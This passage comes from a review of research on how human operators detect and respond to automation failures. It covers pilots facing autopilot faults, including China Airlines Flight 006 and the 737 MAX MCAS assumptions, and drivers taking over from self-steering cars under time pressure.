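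Strickland and colleagues fitted a model in which each answer has its own running total and the first to reach its threshold determines the response. Advice mainly slowed the total for the answer it contradicted. It did little to speed up the total for the answer it recommended, so participants still had to look at the aircraft before they could respond. This made them less likely to follow the aid blindly, but slower to answer correctly when it was wrong. Those correct answers took 2.48 seconds on average, compared with 2.02 on matching trials without advice. The researchers conclude that an imperfect aid may be a liability when time is very short.

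They also tested whether advice changed the thresholds for the two answers, which would be mathematically equivalent to a head start, and found no support for this. The penalties for errors may explain the conflict with the alarm study. Strickland and colleagues penalised participants nine times as heavily for accepting wrong advice as for rejecting correct advice, and someone who accepted every recommendation would have earned no bonus. Participants did not know the exact figures, but they were told that wrongly accepting advice was much worse than wrongly rejecting it. Strickland and colleagues expect that people might use advice differently if the penalty for accepting a bad recommendation were small. The experiment did not test this, because the penalties stayed the same throughout.

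### Half a second to decide

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, gave 54 people in a driving simulator 0.5, 1.5 or 2.5 seconds to make a choice by pressing a key. The automated car advised them on whether to avoid a possible collision, whether to overtake, or which of two routes to take. They knew that the car's stated accuracy was 90%.

The scores for the choices came from a questionnaire in which 315 people had rated the gain or loss from each combination of advice and decision from −10 to 10. For example, avoiding a collision when the car advised it was rated 5.57 on average, and failing to do so was rated −3.96. With half a second to decide, people fell 48.8% short of the best possible score. The gap was 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 24.4% with 2.5 seconds. In a separate experiment without a deadline, people took 3.5 seconds on average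 and fell 15.4% short.

When they had less time, people followed the car's advice more often in the collision task, but in the other two tasks they more often made the cautious choice, such as staying behind a slow vehicle. One participant explained that there was no time to think, only to press what the voice had said.

The size of the gap is hard to interpret. If the advice is right 90% of the time, following it is the better choice in all three tasks, based on the average ratings. When the car advises against avoiding, for example, following the advice has an expected score of 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.1, compared with 0.8 for avoiding anyway. Following the advice more often should therefore have brought people closer to the best score in the collision task. The change in behaviour is firmer evidence than the percentages. Participants also never saw the outcome of a choice, so neither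 a crash nor a needless manoeuvre had any consequences for them.

Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling takeover decisions in driving automation*, fitted an evidence accumulation model to data from 64 drivers whose car asked them to take over 150 metres before roadworks. This gave them 13.5 seconds at 40 km/h and 5.4 seconds at 100 km/h. In the fitted model, the threshold of evidence needed to act starts at about 2.9 units and falls to 1.8 after two seconds and just under 1 after five, so drivers who wait longer act on weaker evidence.

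This shows how urgency could work but does not prove that it works that way. Sheng and colleagues built the falling threshold into the model and decided in advance that speed would affect the rate and driving experience would affect the threshold. A faster car changes both what the driver sees and how much time is left, so the experiment does not separate the two effects.

### When needless responses cost more

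When needless responses are burdensome, people sometimes silence the warning instead of demanding stronger evidence before acting. *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality* (2026) describes an oil rig where the general safety alarm was off so that false alarms would not wake people at 3 a.m. Having the alarm off may have increased the number of deaths in an accident.

Botzer, Meyer and colleagues, in *User Settings of Cue Thresholds for Binary Categorization Decisions*, measured how far people adjust to such costs. They asked 72 engineering students to inspect simulated products with the help of a warning light, and let them choose how strong the signs of a fault had to be before the light turned red. In some batches, students lost 120 points for passing a faulty product and 50 for rejecting an intact one. In others, the penalties were reversed. By the cost comparison in the first section,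 students should have rejected a product when the probability of a fault exceeded 29% under the first penalties and 71% under the second.

The light responded to a measurement of each product. If 15% of products are faulty, then under the first penalties the light should turn red when the measurement is at least 2.4 times as likely to come from a faulty product as from an intact one. Under the second penalties, this threshold rises to 13.6. The students should therefore have raised the threshold by a factor of almost six when needless rejections came to carry the larger penalty. On average they raised it by a factor of only about 1.6, and practice did not bring them closer. Like Massey and Wu's participants, they responded to the conditions in the right direction but too weakly.

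Some students could see the probability of a fault after a red or a green light for every setting they considered. They adjusted almost correctly to how often faults occurred, but not to the penalties. Telling operators how often an alarm is right may help them allow for how rare failures are without making them weigh the penalties properly. The students also overruled the light in 5% to 10% of cases, although it was their only evidence about each product and they should always have followed it.

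People can also respond to high stakes by checking again. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, showed 72 students blurred pictures of nine digits for one second each and asked whether a 3 was among them. An imperfect aid also indicated whether a 3 was present. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one lost 10, and students could give up 2 points to see the picture for another three seconds. A second look was therefore worth the 2 points if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

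Half of the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were identical, but the cancer group checked again more often, mainly when the aid was prone to false alarms. The two versions also used different colours and labels, so perceived danger may not be the only cause. Students in both groups checked more often after the aid indicated no target, even when both of its answers were equally reliable, which suggests they particularly wanted to avoid missing a target.

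Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, describe evidence that people accept a little uncertainty when they comply with an alarm, but not when they contradict it. This fits the head start that alarms gave in the accumulation model. The asymmetry matters most in a silent failure, when the operator has to contradict the system to intervene.

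### Reluctance to interrupt

Intervening can have social drawbacks. *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting* (Kawai, Lala and colleagues, 2024) describes an animated agent that listens to people talk and gives short, sympathetic replies. A remote operator could follow the conversation and take over by clicking on a microphone. In pilot experiments, the researchers told operators to step in whenever they felt the user was losing interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences. Users rated the supervised agent no better than one that ran by itself.

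The researchers suggest that the operators may not have had time to get used to the system, may have felt that it was rude to interrupt, or may have been unable to tell when to take over. The pilot documented the operators' reluctance but did not test these explanations against each other, so it does not establish that they held back because interrupting felt rude.

Kawai and colleagues then let the operator take over only when prompted. Triggers for a prompt included four seconds of silence from the user and three stock replies in a row from the agent. In the main experiment, the 20 users of this version rated the agent as more empathetic and more interested than the 20 users of the fully automatic version did, but not as significantly more natural or better timed. A prompt both tells the operator when to act and gives permission to interrupt, so its success could mean either that operators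 had previously held back for social reasons or that they had misjudged when to step in.

### Time, cost and speed of failure together

None of these experiments varied time pressure, penalties and the speed of failure together. The luggage studies isolate the effect of time pressure because they changed the deadline but kept the images and the aid the same. Botzer and colleagues isolate the effect of penalties, but let students take as long as they liked. In both tasks the fault was either present from the start or absent, so no fault developed while people were deciding.

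Under the accumulation model, these factors should affect each other. If the loss from a needless stop becomes ten times as large, the operator should require ten times higher odds of failure before acting. In the example above, where clear signs move the total by 1 unit a second, collecting the extra evidence takes about 1.2 seconds. If the signs are a quarter as strong, as they might be early in a gradual failure, it takes about 18 seconds, because the delay is inversely proportional to the square of the signs' strength. As with the alarm rules in the previous section, extra caution adds the most delay when the signs are faint, so a pause that causes little loss would save the most time then.

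Real operators may react less strongly than this. The students in Botzer's study made only about a quarter of the adjustment that the penalties warranted, measured on the model's logarithmic scale. An operator who did the same would wait 0.3 seconds longer for the clear fault and 5 seconds longer for the faint one, and would make more needless stops than the new cost justified.

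## Pilots facing fast and slow autopilot faults

A fault in an aircraft keeps developing while the pilot decides how to respond. Flight simulators let researchers choose how fast a fault develops and how much of it the pilot can see. In 1967 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was preparing for automatic landings in very poor visibility, funded an experiment on whether pilots could catch an autopilot failure close to the ground.

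### A control that drifts and a control that stops

*Pilot Failure Detection Performance with Three Levels of Fault Warning Information* (Vreuls, Barnebey and colleagues, 1968) describes an experiment in which 18 pilots, most of them from airlines, each flew 39 approaches in a Boeing 707 simulator with frosted windows. On many approaches, the autopilot lost control of either pitch (the angle of the nose) or roll (the tilt of the wings) between 450 and 50 feet above the ground. In a dead failure, the autopilot stopped responding to its instruments. In a slow drift, it also began to move the controls when it should not have, for instance by moving the control column forwards or backwards at half an inch a second. A failure counted as missed if the pilot had not noticed it within 30 seconds.

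According to Gawron, the pilots missed 39 of 216 dead failures (18%) but 5 of 216 drifts (2%). Without a warning light, they took 15.7 seconds on average to detect a dead failure and 7.2 seconds to detect a drift. The aircraft was descending at about 10 feet a second, so a pilot whose autopilot went dead at 200 feet would typically have noticed at about 40 feet. If the autopilot had started to drift at 200 feet, the pilot would typically have noticed at about 125 feet.

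The drift was easier to catch because the column moved, the nose followed, and the aircraft went a little further off its path every second. A dead autopilot leaves the controls where they were, and an aircraft in balance stays on the right path until the wind pushes it off. The gusts in this simulation never exceeded 2 knots. Until the aircraft needs a correction, a dead autopilot looks almost the same as a working one. After that, the pilot has to notice that the autopilot has not made the correction.

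Both failures were gradual by the definitions used so far. In the dead failure, the autopilot stopped working instantly, but the harmful error is the departure from the flight path, which grew more slowly after a dead failure than during a drift.

The experiment also included a more extreme case. At 50 feet, the autopilot should begin the flare, the manoeuvre that raises the nose for landing, and a light should come on. On some approaches neither happened, and the missing light was the only warning, with about five seconds left. Vreuls and colleagues concluded that such lights were inadequate failure warnings below 200 feet.

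A general caution light reduced the number of misses. For dead failures, the pilots did best when a panel also showed which part had failed. The 216 failures of each kind include those with warnings, so pilots without warnings must have missed more than 18% of the dead failures. The miss rate would probably be higher still in ordinary flying. These pilots must soon have realised that something would fail on every approach, and they kept looking for it, whereas a pilot whose autopilot almost never fails may become complacent.

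### Fast rolls, slow drifts and a faulty instrument

Airline pilots train on their automatic systems, but in the 1990s US rules did not require private pilots to train on an autopilot before using one. In *Automation in General Aviation*, Beringer and Harris (1997) tested how such pilots handled autopilot faults. In the first of two studies, 29 pilots flew a simulated Piper Malibu, a small propeller aircraft. The researchers told them that the study was about the routine use of autopilots, then introduced a different fault every 13 to 15 minutes.

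The table gives the average time pilots took to disconnect the autopilot after the start of three of these faults. Some pilots disconnected it as their first action. Others first held the controls against it or steered through it while trying to work out what was wrong.

| Fault | Speed of the unwanted movement | Disconnected at once | Flew against the autopilot first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast roll | 6° per second | 5.9 s | 26.3 s |
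| Slow roll | 1° per second | 11.7 s | 37.5 s |
| Slow pitch | 0.2° per second | 17.7 s | 46.2 s |

Pilots took longer to respond to slower faults, but the delay grew much less than the time available. From level flight, a roll of 6° per second takes 10 seconds to reach a bank of 60°, the limit in the certification rules. A pilot who disconnected the autopilot after 5.9 seconds had about 4 seconds left. At 1° per second, the roll takes a minute, and the average pilot who disconnected at once had 48 seconds left.

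The right-hand column reflects both noticing and waiting, because a pilot holding the controls against the autopilot has already noticed something. Waiting could have benefits. Some organisations preferred their pilots to keep using an autopilot that was only mildly faulty, and a pilot who owned the aircraft could save on repairs by observing the fault for the technician. Pilots waited more often when the fault was slower. Ten flew against the autopilot during the fast roll, 13 during the slow roll and at least 16 during the slow change of pitch. Three pilots never diagnosed the pitch fault and flew by hand with the autopilot still on.

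The second study used more extreme faults and 24 pilots, some of whom had taken part nine months earlier. In one fault, the autopilot drove the controls to their stop and rolled the aircraft at 12° to 15° per second. Every pilot reacted within 5 seconds. Half had disconnected the autopilot by 3.1 seconds, but the slowest took 42.8 seconds. At 15° per second, the aircraft reaches the 60° limit in 4 seconds, so the typical pilot had less than a second to spare. Most avoided the limit because they turned the controls the other way before or while disconnecting.

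The subtlest fault was in the attitude indicator, the instrument that shows whether the wings are level. It drifted slowly until it showed a right bank of 25° to 30° in level flight, and the autopilot followed it and banked the aircraft to the left. Pilots took between 12.7 and 263 seconds to recognise the general problem, with a median of 34.8. They typically levelled the wings sooner, after about 22 seconds, helped by a faint horizon between layers of cloud. The aircraft still reached an average bank of 48°, compared with 38° in the violent roll. The slow fault gave pilots more time, but it affected the instrument they would normally use to detect it.

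The times for slow pitch faults in this study ranged from 0.3 to 73.7 seconds. The shortest can hardly have been a reaction to the fault, because the nose would have moved by less than a tenth of a degree. Gawron's review gives some misleading ranges for the first study. It lists 11.8 to 53.8 seconds for the fast roll, but these are the longest time in each of the two groups of pilots. Its range for slow pitch, 21.2 to 85.1 seconds, is actually the two longest times for slow roll.

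These results bear on how the FAA certified autopilots for small aircraft. After noticing a fault, a test pilot had to wait three seconds before intervening, or one second on an automatic approach, and the aircraft had to stay within the 60° limit during that time. With one second allowed for noticing an obvious fault, a pilot in cruise had four seconds. In the fast roll, even pilots who disconnected at once needed 5.9 seconds on average. According to a 1983 article that Beringer and Harris quote, no known study supported the three seconds, although someone at the FAA suggested that the figure came from tests of airline pilots in the 1960s. Beringer and Harris considered the rule adequate for violent faults with a simple remedy and recommended a longer delay for subtle ones.

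### Watching the autopilot or flying by hand

Researchers have disagreed since the 1970s about whether pilots notice faults sooner when they steer the aircraft themselves. The landing experiments suggest that steering makes detection worse. In Ephrath and Curry's experiment, described in the first section, professional pilots overlooked failures only in the axis they were steering. Vreuls and colleagues had already found that pilots were worse at detecting faults when they steered a single axis by hand than when they monitored a full autopilot.

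*The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload* (Wickens and Kessel, 1977) found the opposite with a simpler task. Five people either used a joystick to keep a cursor on a moving target or watched a simulated autopilot do it. Occasionally, the cursor suddenly began to respond differently. People detected this faster when they were steering, and only slightly less accurately. In an earlier experiment by Young, which Wickens and Kessel discuss, people who only watched took two to five times as long as people who steered.

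Wickens and Kessel explain why either steering or watching an autopilot could make faults easier to detect. A person who steers knows how they have just moved the stick, so they can predict more exactly what should happen next. They can also feel their hand working differently after a fault. But if they adapt to the fault successfully, the error disappears from the screen and only the feeling in their hand remains. People tend to trust their eyes over that feeling when the two conflict. Someone watching an autopilot has only the screen, but the error stays there if the autopilot does not adapt to the fault.

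In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens separated the people who steered from those who watched, so that neither group could use what it had learned in the other role. The group that steered was this time both faster and more accurate, and its advantage on a combined score of speed and accuracy was about five times as large as in their earlier study. People who had practised steering also did better when they later monitored. Practice at monitoring gave people who later steered only a small benefit, which was gone by the second day of testing. This supports giving pilots regular practice in flying by hand even if they will mostly monitor. But the participants were students who met about five failures in each 150-second trial, whereas a pilot may go years without one.

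Rouse proposed that steering helps when it supplies clues to the fault and leaves enough attention to use them. The follow-up experiment partly supports this. When participants also had to control a second, unstable cursor, detection suffered somewhat more among those who were steering, but they still detected faults better than those who watched. The type of extra work also matters. In a later experiment that Gawron describes, mental arithmetic interfered with monitoring, while a second steering task interfered with detecting faults when steering by hand.

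The studies also used different faults. Rouse's proposal covers this difference only if "clues" includes the way a fault feels. Ephrath's faults pushed the aircraft off its path, and a pilot who is steering may correct the push as if wind had caused it, without asking why it continues. In the joystick experiments, the fault changed the control, which the operator can feel by hand. Flying by hand should therefore help most with faults that change how the aircraft responds, and least with faults that look like ordinary disturbances.

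### How an autopilot hides a fault

A working autopilot can hide a fault elsewhere in the aircraft because it corrects the disturbances the fault causes. Researchers call this masking, and the valve that kept Bainbridge's leaking tank full hid the leak in the same way. If something slowly starts to pitch the nose down, the autopilot keeps the aircraft level by applying more and more nose-up control. When the autopilot reaches its limit or somebody disconnects it, the accumulated force acts on the aircraft at once, and the pilot faces a sudden failure.

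Beringer and Harris included a fault of this kind, a runaway trim motor, in their second study. Trim is an adjustment at the tail that holds the nose at a chosen angle so that the pilot doesn't have to keep pressing on the controls. In the simulation, the motor kept trimming the aircraft nose-down, and the autopilot held the nose up for the first few seconds. Disconnecting the autopilot removed this support. The pilot could interrupt the trim by holding down the disconnect button, but only pulling the right circuit breaker ended the fault.

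Half the pilots acted within about 6 seconds, but the median time to pull the breaker was 16 seconds. Thirteen of the 24 failed to recover, and the researchers had to stop the simulation because the aircraft was flying too fast or still descending steeply within 100 feet of the ground. One pilot's aircraft went from 2.6° nose-up to 18.3° nose-down in under seven seconds. Half the pilots also had a warning tone, which made no visible difference, although the groups were too small to be conclusive. The real autopilot that the simulator imitated disconnects itself when the trim runs away. Beringer and Harris left this protection out because some other autopilots lack it, so the failure rate applies to those.

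Van Den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues (2025), in *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight*, tested slower faults at Delft University of Technology. Twenty commercial pilots flew a moving simulator of a twin-engined Piper Seneca. In one scenario, the left engine lost all its power over 60 seconds. In the other, ice built up and made the elevator, the control surface that governs pitch, less effective, so the nose tended to rise. Each pilot met both faults twice, once on autopilot and once flying by hand, with four other flights mixed in. The pilots believed they were judging the simulator's realism and had been told to call out anything unusual.

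The pilots noticed the engine failure after about 20 seconds on average, both on autopilot and in manual flight. On autopilot, 13 of the 20 first saw the drop in an engine gauge, while in manual flight 13 first felt the aircraft roll and turn. The consequences developed more slowly on autopilot. If nobody acted, the aircraft would bank by 45° within 22 seconds in manual flight, but on autopilot it would not enter a spin until 72 seconds. A pilot may therefore have more time to respond to a fault that the autopilot masks, provided there is some other way to notice it.

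The instruments gave no direct indication of the icing. Pilots noticed it after 77.7 seconds on average on autopilot and 69.8 seconds when flying by hand, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. More worryingly, eight of the 20 pilots on autopilot noticed only when the aircraft began to stall (the wings no longer produced enough lift), compared with two when flying by hand. Van Den Eijkel and colleagues suggest that these two had been correcting for the fault without realising it, which would have hidden it much as an autopilot's corrections do.

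The control column in this simulator moved with the autopilot's corrections, and for 12 pilots this movement was the only sign of the icing they noticed before the stall. Those who kept a hand on the column noticed 23 seconds earlier on average. During the engine failure, the column turned by 30° and 13 pilots were holding it, but no pilot named it as their first clue. Many newer aircraft have controls that stay still while the autopilot works, which would remove this clue. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, suggests that people with older autopilots rest a knee or a hand against the trim wheel to feel whether it is moving.

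### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP was cruising at 41,000 feet from Taipei to Los Angeles with 274 people on board when the outer engine on its right wing lost power. The flight engineer saw this on the gauges and told the captain. With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to turn and roll to the right. A pilot would normally counter this with the rudder, but the autopilot could not, so it turned the control wheel to the left instead.

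The flight recorder data in the NTSB's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986) show that the tilt of the wings gave little sign of the problem.

| Time | Control wheel | Bank |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left | about 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | about 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

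In the first 73 seconds of this record, the autopilot more than tripled its correction while the bank hardly changed. The correction reached its limit at 22.9°. The aircraft was still losing speed, which made the same correction less effective, and it began to roll to the right, against the correction. It took 50 seconds to reach 23° of right bank and only 17 more to reach 64°.

The crew were busy with other things. The flight engineer was trying to restart the engine, the first officer was asking air traffic control for a lower altitude, and the captain was concerned about the falling speed. The captain disconnected the autopilot so that he could lower the nose faster. Moments later his attitude indicator appeared to spin, and the aircraft entered cloud. The first officer's indicator looked the same, so the captain concluded that both had malfunctioned. The aircraft lost more than 10,000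 feet in the next 33 seconds, rolled all the way over and shed parts of its tail. The captain regained control at about 9,500 feet, after the aircraft came out of the cloud and he could see the horizon. Two people were seriously injured.

The NTSB named the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the flight instruments as the probable cause, and his over-reliance on the autopilot as a contributing factor. He had evidence of the problem from the control wheel, which had turned steadily for a minute, and from the indicators, which showed the growing bank after the wheel reached its limit. But the attitude indicator alone would have reassured him for most of the time in which the problem was easy to correct. A display of how close the autopilot was to its limit would have shown the drift when the bank angle did not. He also never used the rudder before he lost control.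 If he had used it early, the autopilot would have had much less to correct, and disconnecting it would have been less dangerous.

### The reaction assumed for the 737 MAX

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX 8, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which Boeing had added because the aircraft's new engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If even one of the two sensors showed that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the trim at the tail to push the nose down.

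*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (NTSB, 2019) describes how Boeing expected pilots to react if MCAS operated when it should not. Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement and "take immediate action" to relieve the forces on the controls. It also assumed that if the trim kept running, they would recognise a runaway and switch off the trim motor. The report quotes no number of seconds for "immediate". Based on these assumptions, Boeing rated the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The rating determined how much protection the design needed.

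Boeing tested the assumption in a simulator by moving the trim as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the control forces increase and noticed the nose going down. The test did not include the sensor failure that could trigger MCAS. In both accidents, the faulty sensor reading also caused warnings that the speed and height readings on the two sides of the cockpit differed, and set off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. Unlike the pilots in the test, the accident crews had to pick out the trim fault from among these alerts.

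The trim also ran intermittently. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, it ran nose-down for about 10 seconds. The pilots used switches on their control wheels to trim the nose back up. Five seconds after they finished, MCAS trimmed it down again. They then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which would have kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them. Over the next six minutes, MCAS moved the trim more than 20 times. The crew fully countered all but the last few movements.

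The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions had not adequately allowed for how several alerts affect pilots' responses. It reported the repeated trim movements but did not single out the interruptions between them as a reason for the pilots' behaviour, though they may well have contributed. A continuous runaway gives stronger evidence of a fault with every second, whereas each successful correction on the Lion Air flight removed the symptom and left the cause in place. A crew that treats each movement as a separate disturbance has to start recognising the fault from scratch each time. Flying by hand gave the pilots strong clues through the control forces, but it also kept them busy making corrections that hid the pattern.

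A different Lion Air crew had recognized the problem on the same aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor fault. After several corrections, they noticed that the trim was moving by itself, and the captain switched off its motor. When he switched it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew also seem to have used the cut-off switches, after the second automatic trim movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling to hold it level. The recorder showed electric trim working again shortly before the crash, which suggests that the switches were back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more.

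The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said in a statement that neither crew had responded as the manufacturer and the regulator had expected, and that the recommendations were not an analysis of the pilots' actions. The NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers to consider every alert a failure could produce when they assume pilots will respond to it immediately. It also asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions, and called for systems that show pilots which action to take first when several alerts sound at once.

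## Drivers supervising a car that steers itself

The pilot studies compared only a few fault speeds, and some of the faults differed in kind as well as in speed. A car on a bend allows a cleaner test, because the same kind of steering fault can take it off the road in two seconds or twenty, depending on the size of the fault. Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues at the University of Leeds ran such a test in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (2020).

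### One fault at many speeds

Twenty staff and students sat in a driving simulator that showed an empty road 3 metres wide, with a long bend. The car steered itself at about 18 mph (29 km/h), and the participants rested their hands on the wheel, which turned as the car steered. Between 5 and 9 seconds into each 15-second trial, the automation began to turn the car slightly too much or too little, and no alarm sounded. The participants had to keep the car on the road, and they took control by pulling a paddle behind the wheel.

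Mole and colleagues measured the time to lane crossing, which is how long the car would take to reach the edge of the road if nobody acted. They measured it when the fault began (the time budget) and again when the driver pulled the paddle (the safety margin). Each participant repeatedly met four faults that differed only in the size of the steering bias. The largest bias turned the car off course by 5.7° per second and gave a time budget of 2.2 seconds, while the smallest turned it by 0.3° per second and gave 9.6 seconds. Another 24 faults, with budgets of up to 19.5 seconds, kept the trials unpredictable. All these failures were gradual, since the car's distance from its proper path grew from zero, but the fastest came close to being sudden.

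Without any other task, the average result followed a straight line:

safety margin ≈ 0.33 s + 0.36 × time budget.

When drivers had 2.5 seconds to respond, the typical driver reacted after 1.3 seconds and had 1.2 seconds left. When they had 4.7 seconds, the typical driver reacted after 2.7 seconds and had 2.0 seconds left. For each extra second available, drivers reacted 0.64 seconds later and had 0.36 seconds more left. Like the private pilots who faced fast and slow rolls, they responded later to slower faults but still had more time left.

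Their timing also became less regular. The typical standard deviation of one driver's margins grew almost in proportion to the budget, from about 0.2 seconds with a budget of 2.5 seconds to almost 0.4 seconds with a budget of 4.7 seconds.

### What makes a driver act

The Leeds drivers' responses fell between two patterns. In the first, drivers need a fixed time to notice a fault and respond, so they react equally fast to every fault, and each extra second of budget adds a second to the margin. In the second, drivers wait until the danger reaches a fixed level, such as two seconds from the edge, so the margin never changes.

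Evidence accumulation predicts something in between, because a small error that lasts a long time counts as much as a large one that lasts a short time. It implies that drivers act on a smaller error when the fault is slow. The table compares the margins each rule would leave, with each rule set to match the fitted line at a budget of 4.7 seconds. The last column assumes drivers add up the angle between the car's heading and the direction of the road, and ignores random variation.

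| Time budget | Fitted line | Fixed reaction time | Fixed danger threshold | Accumulated heading error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 1.2 s | off the road | 2.0 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 2.9 s | 4.4 s | 2.0 s | 3.1 s |
| 9.5 s | 3.8 s | 6.8 s | 2.0 s | 4.1 s |

The accumulated-error rule comes much closer than the other two. Under a constant steering bias, the heading error grows in proportion to time, so its running total and the car's sideways drift both grow with the square of time. The total therefore reaches the driver's threshold after the same share of the budget each time, here about 57%, leaving 43% as the margin.

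This does not prove that drivers add up errors. The running total of the heading error is proportional to the distance the car has drifted, so a driver who acted whenever the car was about half a metre off its path would produce the same column. Mole and colleagues propose accumulation as a possible explanation, but the line they fitted describes the reactions without modelling the process behind them.

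Some support comes from a simpler task, keeping a virtual pole upright by moving a cart underneath it, which Zgonnikov and Markkula (2019) modelled in *Evidence accumulation account of human operators' decisions in intermittent control*. In earlier experiments, people had started their corrections at widely varying angles and had often ignored tilts much larger than a fixed threshold would suggest. An accumulation model reproduced this spread when each simulated attempt began at a tilt drawn from the human data, but not when every attempt began at the same tilt.

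Whatever the explanation, reaction times to a fast fault are a poor guide to reaction times to a slow one. An engineer who measured a reaction time of 1.3 seconds with a time budget of 2.5 seconds might expect a margin of 8.2 seconds with a budget of 9.5 seconds. The fitted line gives a margin less than half that long.

### Distraction and ordinary variation

In half the trials, participants also listened for two target letters in a stream of other items, pressed a button when they heard one, and reported afterwards how many they had heard. This task reduced the safety margin by about 0.1 seconds at every fault speed, even though it did not occupy their eyes and they could press the button with a thumb while keeping their fingers on the paddles. It also seems to have made the margin about 10% more variable, although the size of the increase is uncertain.

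For the same margin, drivers' first steering correction was about 12% smaller with the listening task than without it, so they did not make up for reacting late by steering more sharply. Mole and colleagues suggest that taking over from automation was unfamiliar enough to need deliberate effort, and that the listening task used up some of that effort. If so, the effect might fade with practice, but drivers of reliable cars would get very little practice at taking over.

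The loss of 0.1 seconds is small compared with the ordinary variation in drivers' reactions. Even without the listening task, the standard deviation of the predicted margins was about 30% of their average. Differences between trials by the same driver accounted for about 61% of the variability, and differences between drivers for about 35%. Most of the rest was uncertainty in the estimates. A manufacturer therefore could not remove most of the risk by accepting only quick drivers, because those drivers also react slowly at times.

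The car left the road in nine trials, or 0.25%, each time after the driver had taken over. To estimate the risk more generally, the researchers simulated new drivers with the same averages and variability. They counted a takeover as unsafe if less than half a second remained. With a time budget of 2 seconds, 1.3% of takeovers were unsafe without the listening task and 4.4% with it. With time budgets above 4 seconds, the figures were about 0.5% and 1.5%.

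Drivers could have this little time to respond on real roads. If a car stopped turning on a typical rural bend at 60 mph, it would cross the edge of its lane in 1.6 seconds. On a gentler motorway bend at 70 mph, it would take 2.7 seconds.

### Drivers who expect a fault

The simulated risks are probably lower than those on real roads. Every trial contained a fault, though some were very slight, and each participant completed 192 trials. There was no traffic and little to look at except the road. However, real drivers might use motion and vehicle sounds as clues, and the simulator provided neither.

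Participants also lost nothing by taking over needlessly. In 2.5% of trials they took over before the fault began, and the researchers left these trials out of the analysis. A driver who had to interrupt a film or a phone call might wait for stronger evidence of a fault, but the experiment did not test this.

Mole and colleagues calculate that if surprise added one second to the driver's reaction time, more than three quarters of failures on the two bends would take the car out of its lane. The one-second figure comes from research in which the car asked the driver to take over. It may be too long for the faster fault, where the fitted line gives a normal reaction time of only 0.7 seconds, but even a much smaller delay would use up most of the margin.

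Watching the road does not always enable a driver to take over safely. In *Using driver monitoring to estimate readiness in automation*, Gonçalves, Goodridge and colleagues (2024) describe an experiment in which drivers had their eyes on the road but could not avoid a crash after a malfunction they had not expected. A camera that checks where a driver is looking would not have detected a problem.

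The fitted line also does not extend to much slower failures. For the *Royal Majesty*'s 33-hour drift, it would predict that the officers acted about 12 hours before the grounding. The Leeds drivers could see the car leaving its path from the start, but the ship's displays showed almost no error, so the officers had little evidence to accumulate.

### When the car asks for help

A car that detects a fault, or reaches the end of the conditions it can handle, can ask the driver to take over. Researchers have studied these takeover requests far more than silent failures. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, nearly all in simulators. Most involved a takeover request, but some measured how drivers responded to an event on the road without one. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual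 conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

Several conditions made a difference of a second or more:

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Long time budget instead of a short one | 1.35 s slower |
| Device in the hand | 1.33 s slower |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Audible request instead of a purely visual one | 1.41 s faster |

The last figure comes from at most five studies. Tasks that involved only listening had no clear effect. The listening task in Leeds did, but each driver there faced so many faults that the researchers could detect a much smaller change.

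Zhang and colleagues distinguish drivers' ability to take over quickly from their motivation to do so. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or adjust their seat first, so a slow takeover can be a sensible use of the time available. A fast takeover can be a sign of danger, because some drivers with little time brake or steer too hard.

Drivers keep more of a longer time budget in reserve when they receive a request to take over. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) collects experiments that varied the time between the request and the point where the automation could no longer cope. In one by Wu, Yao and colleagues, drivers given 3 seconds began to respond after 2.07 seconds on average, and drivers given 15 seconds began after 3.08. The second group kept about 11 of the 12 extra seconds as a safety margin. Drivers facing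 the silent steering fault would have kept about 4 of the 12.

The comparison is rough because the roads and tasks differed, but there is a good reason for the gap. After a request, the driver can start to respond at once, however slowly the danger is developing. In a silent failure, the driver cannot respond until the error is large enough to notice, which takes longest when the failure is slow. A request should therefore save the most time in slow failures, if the car can detect them.

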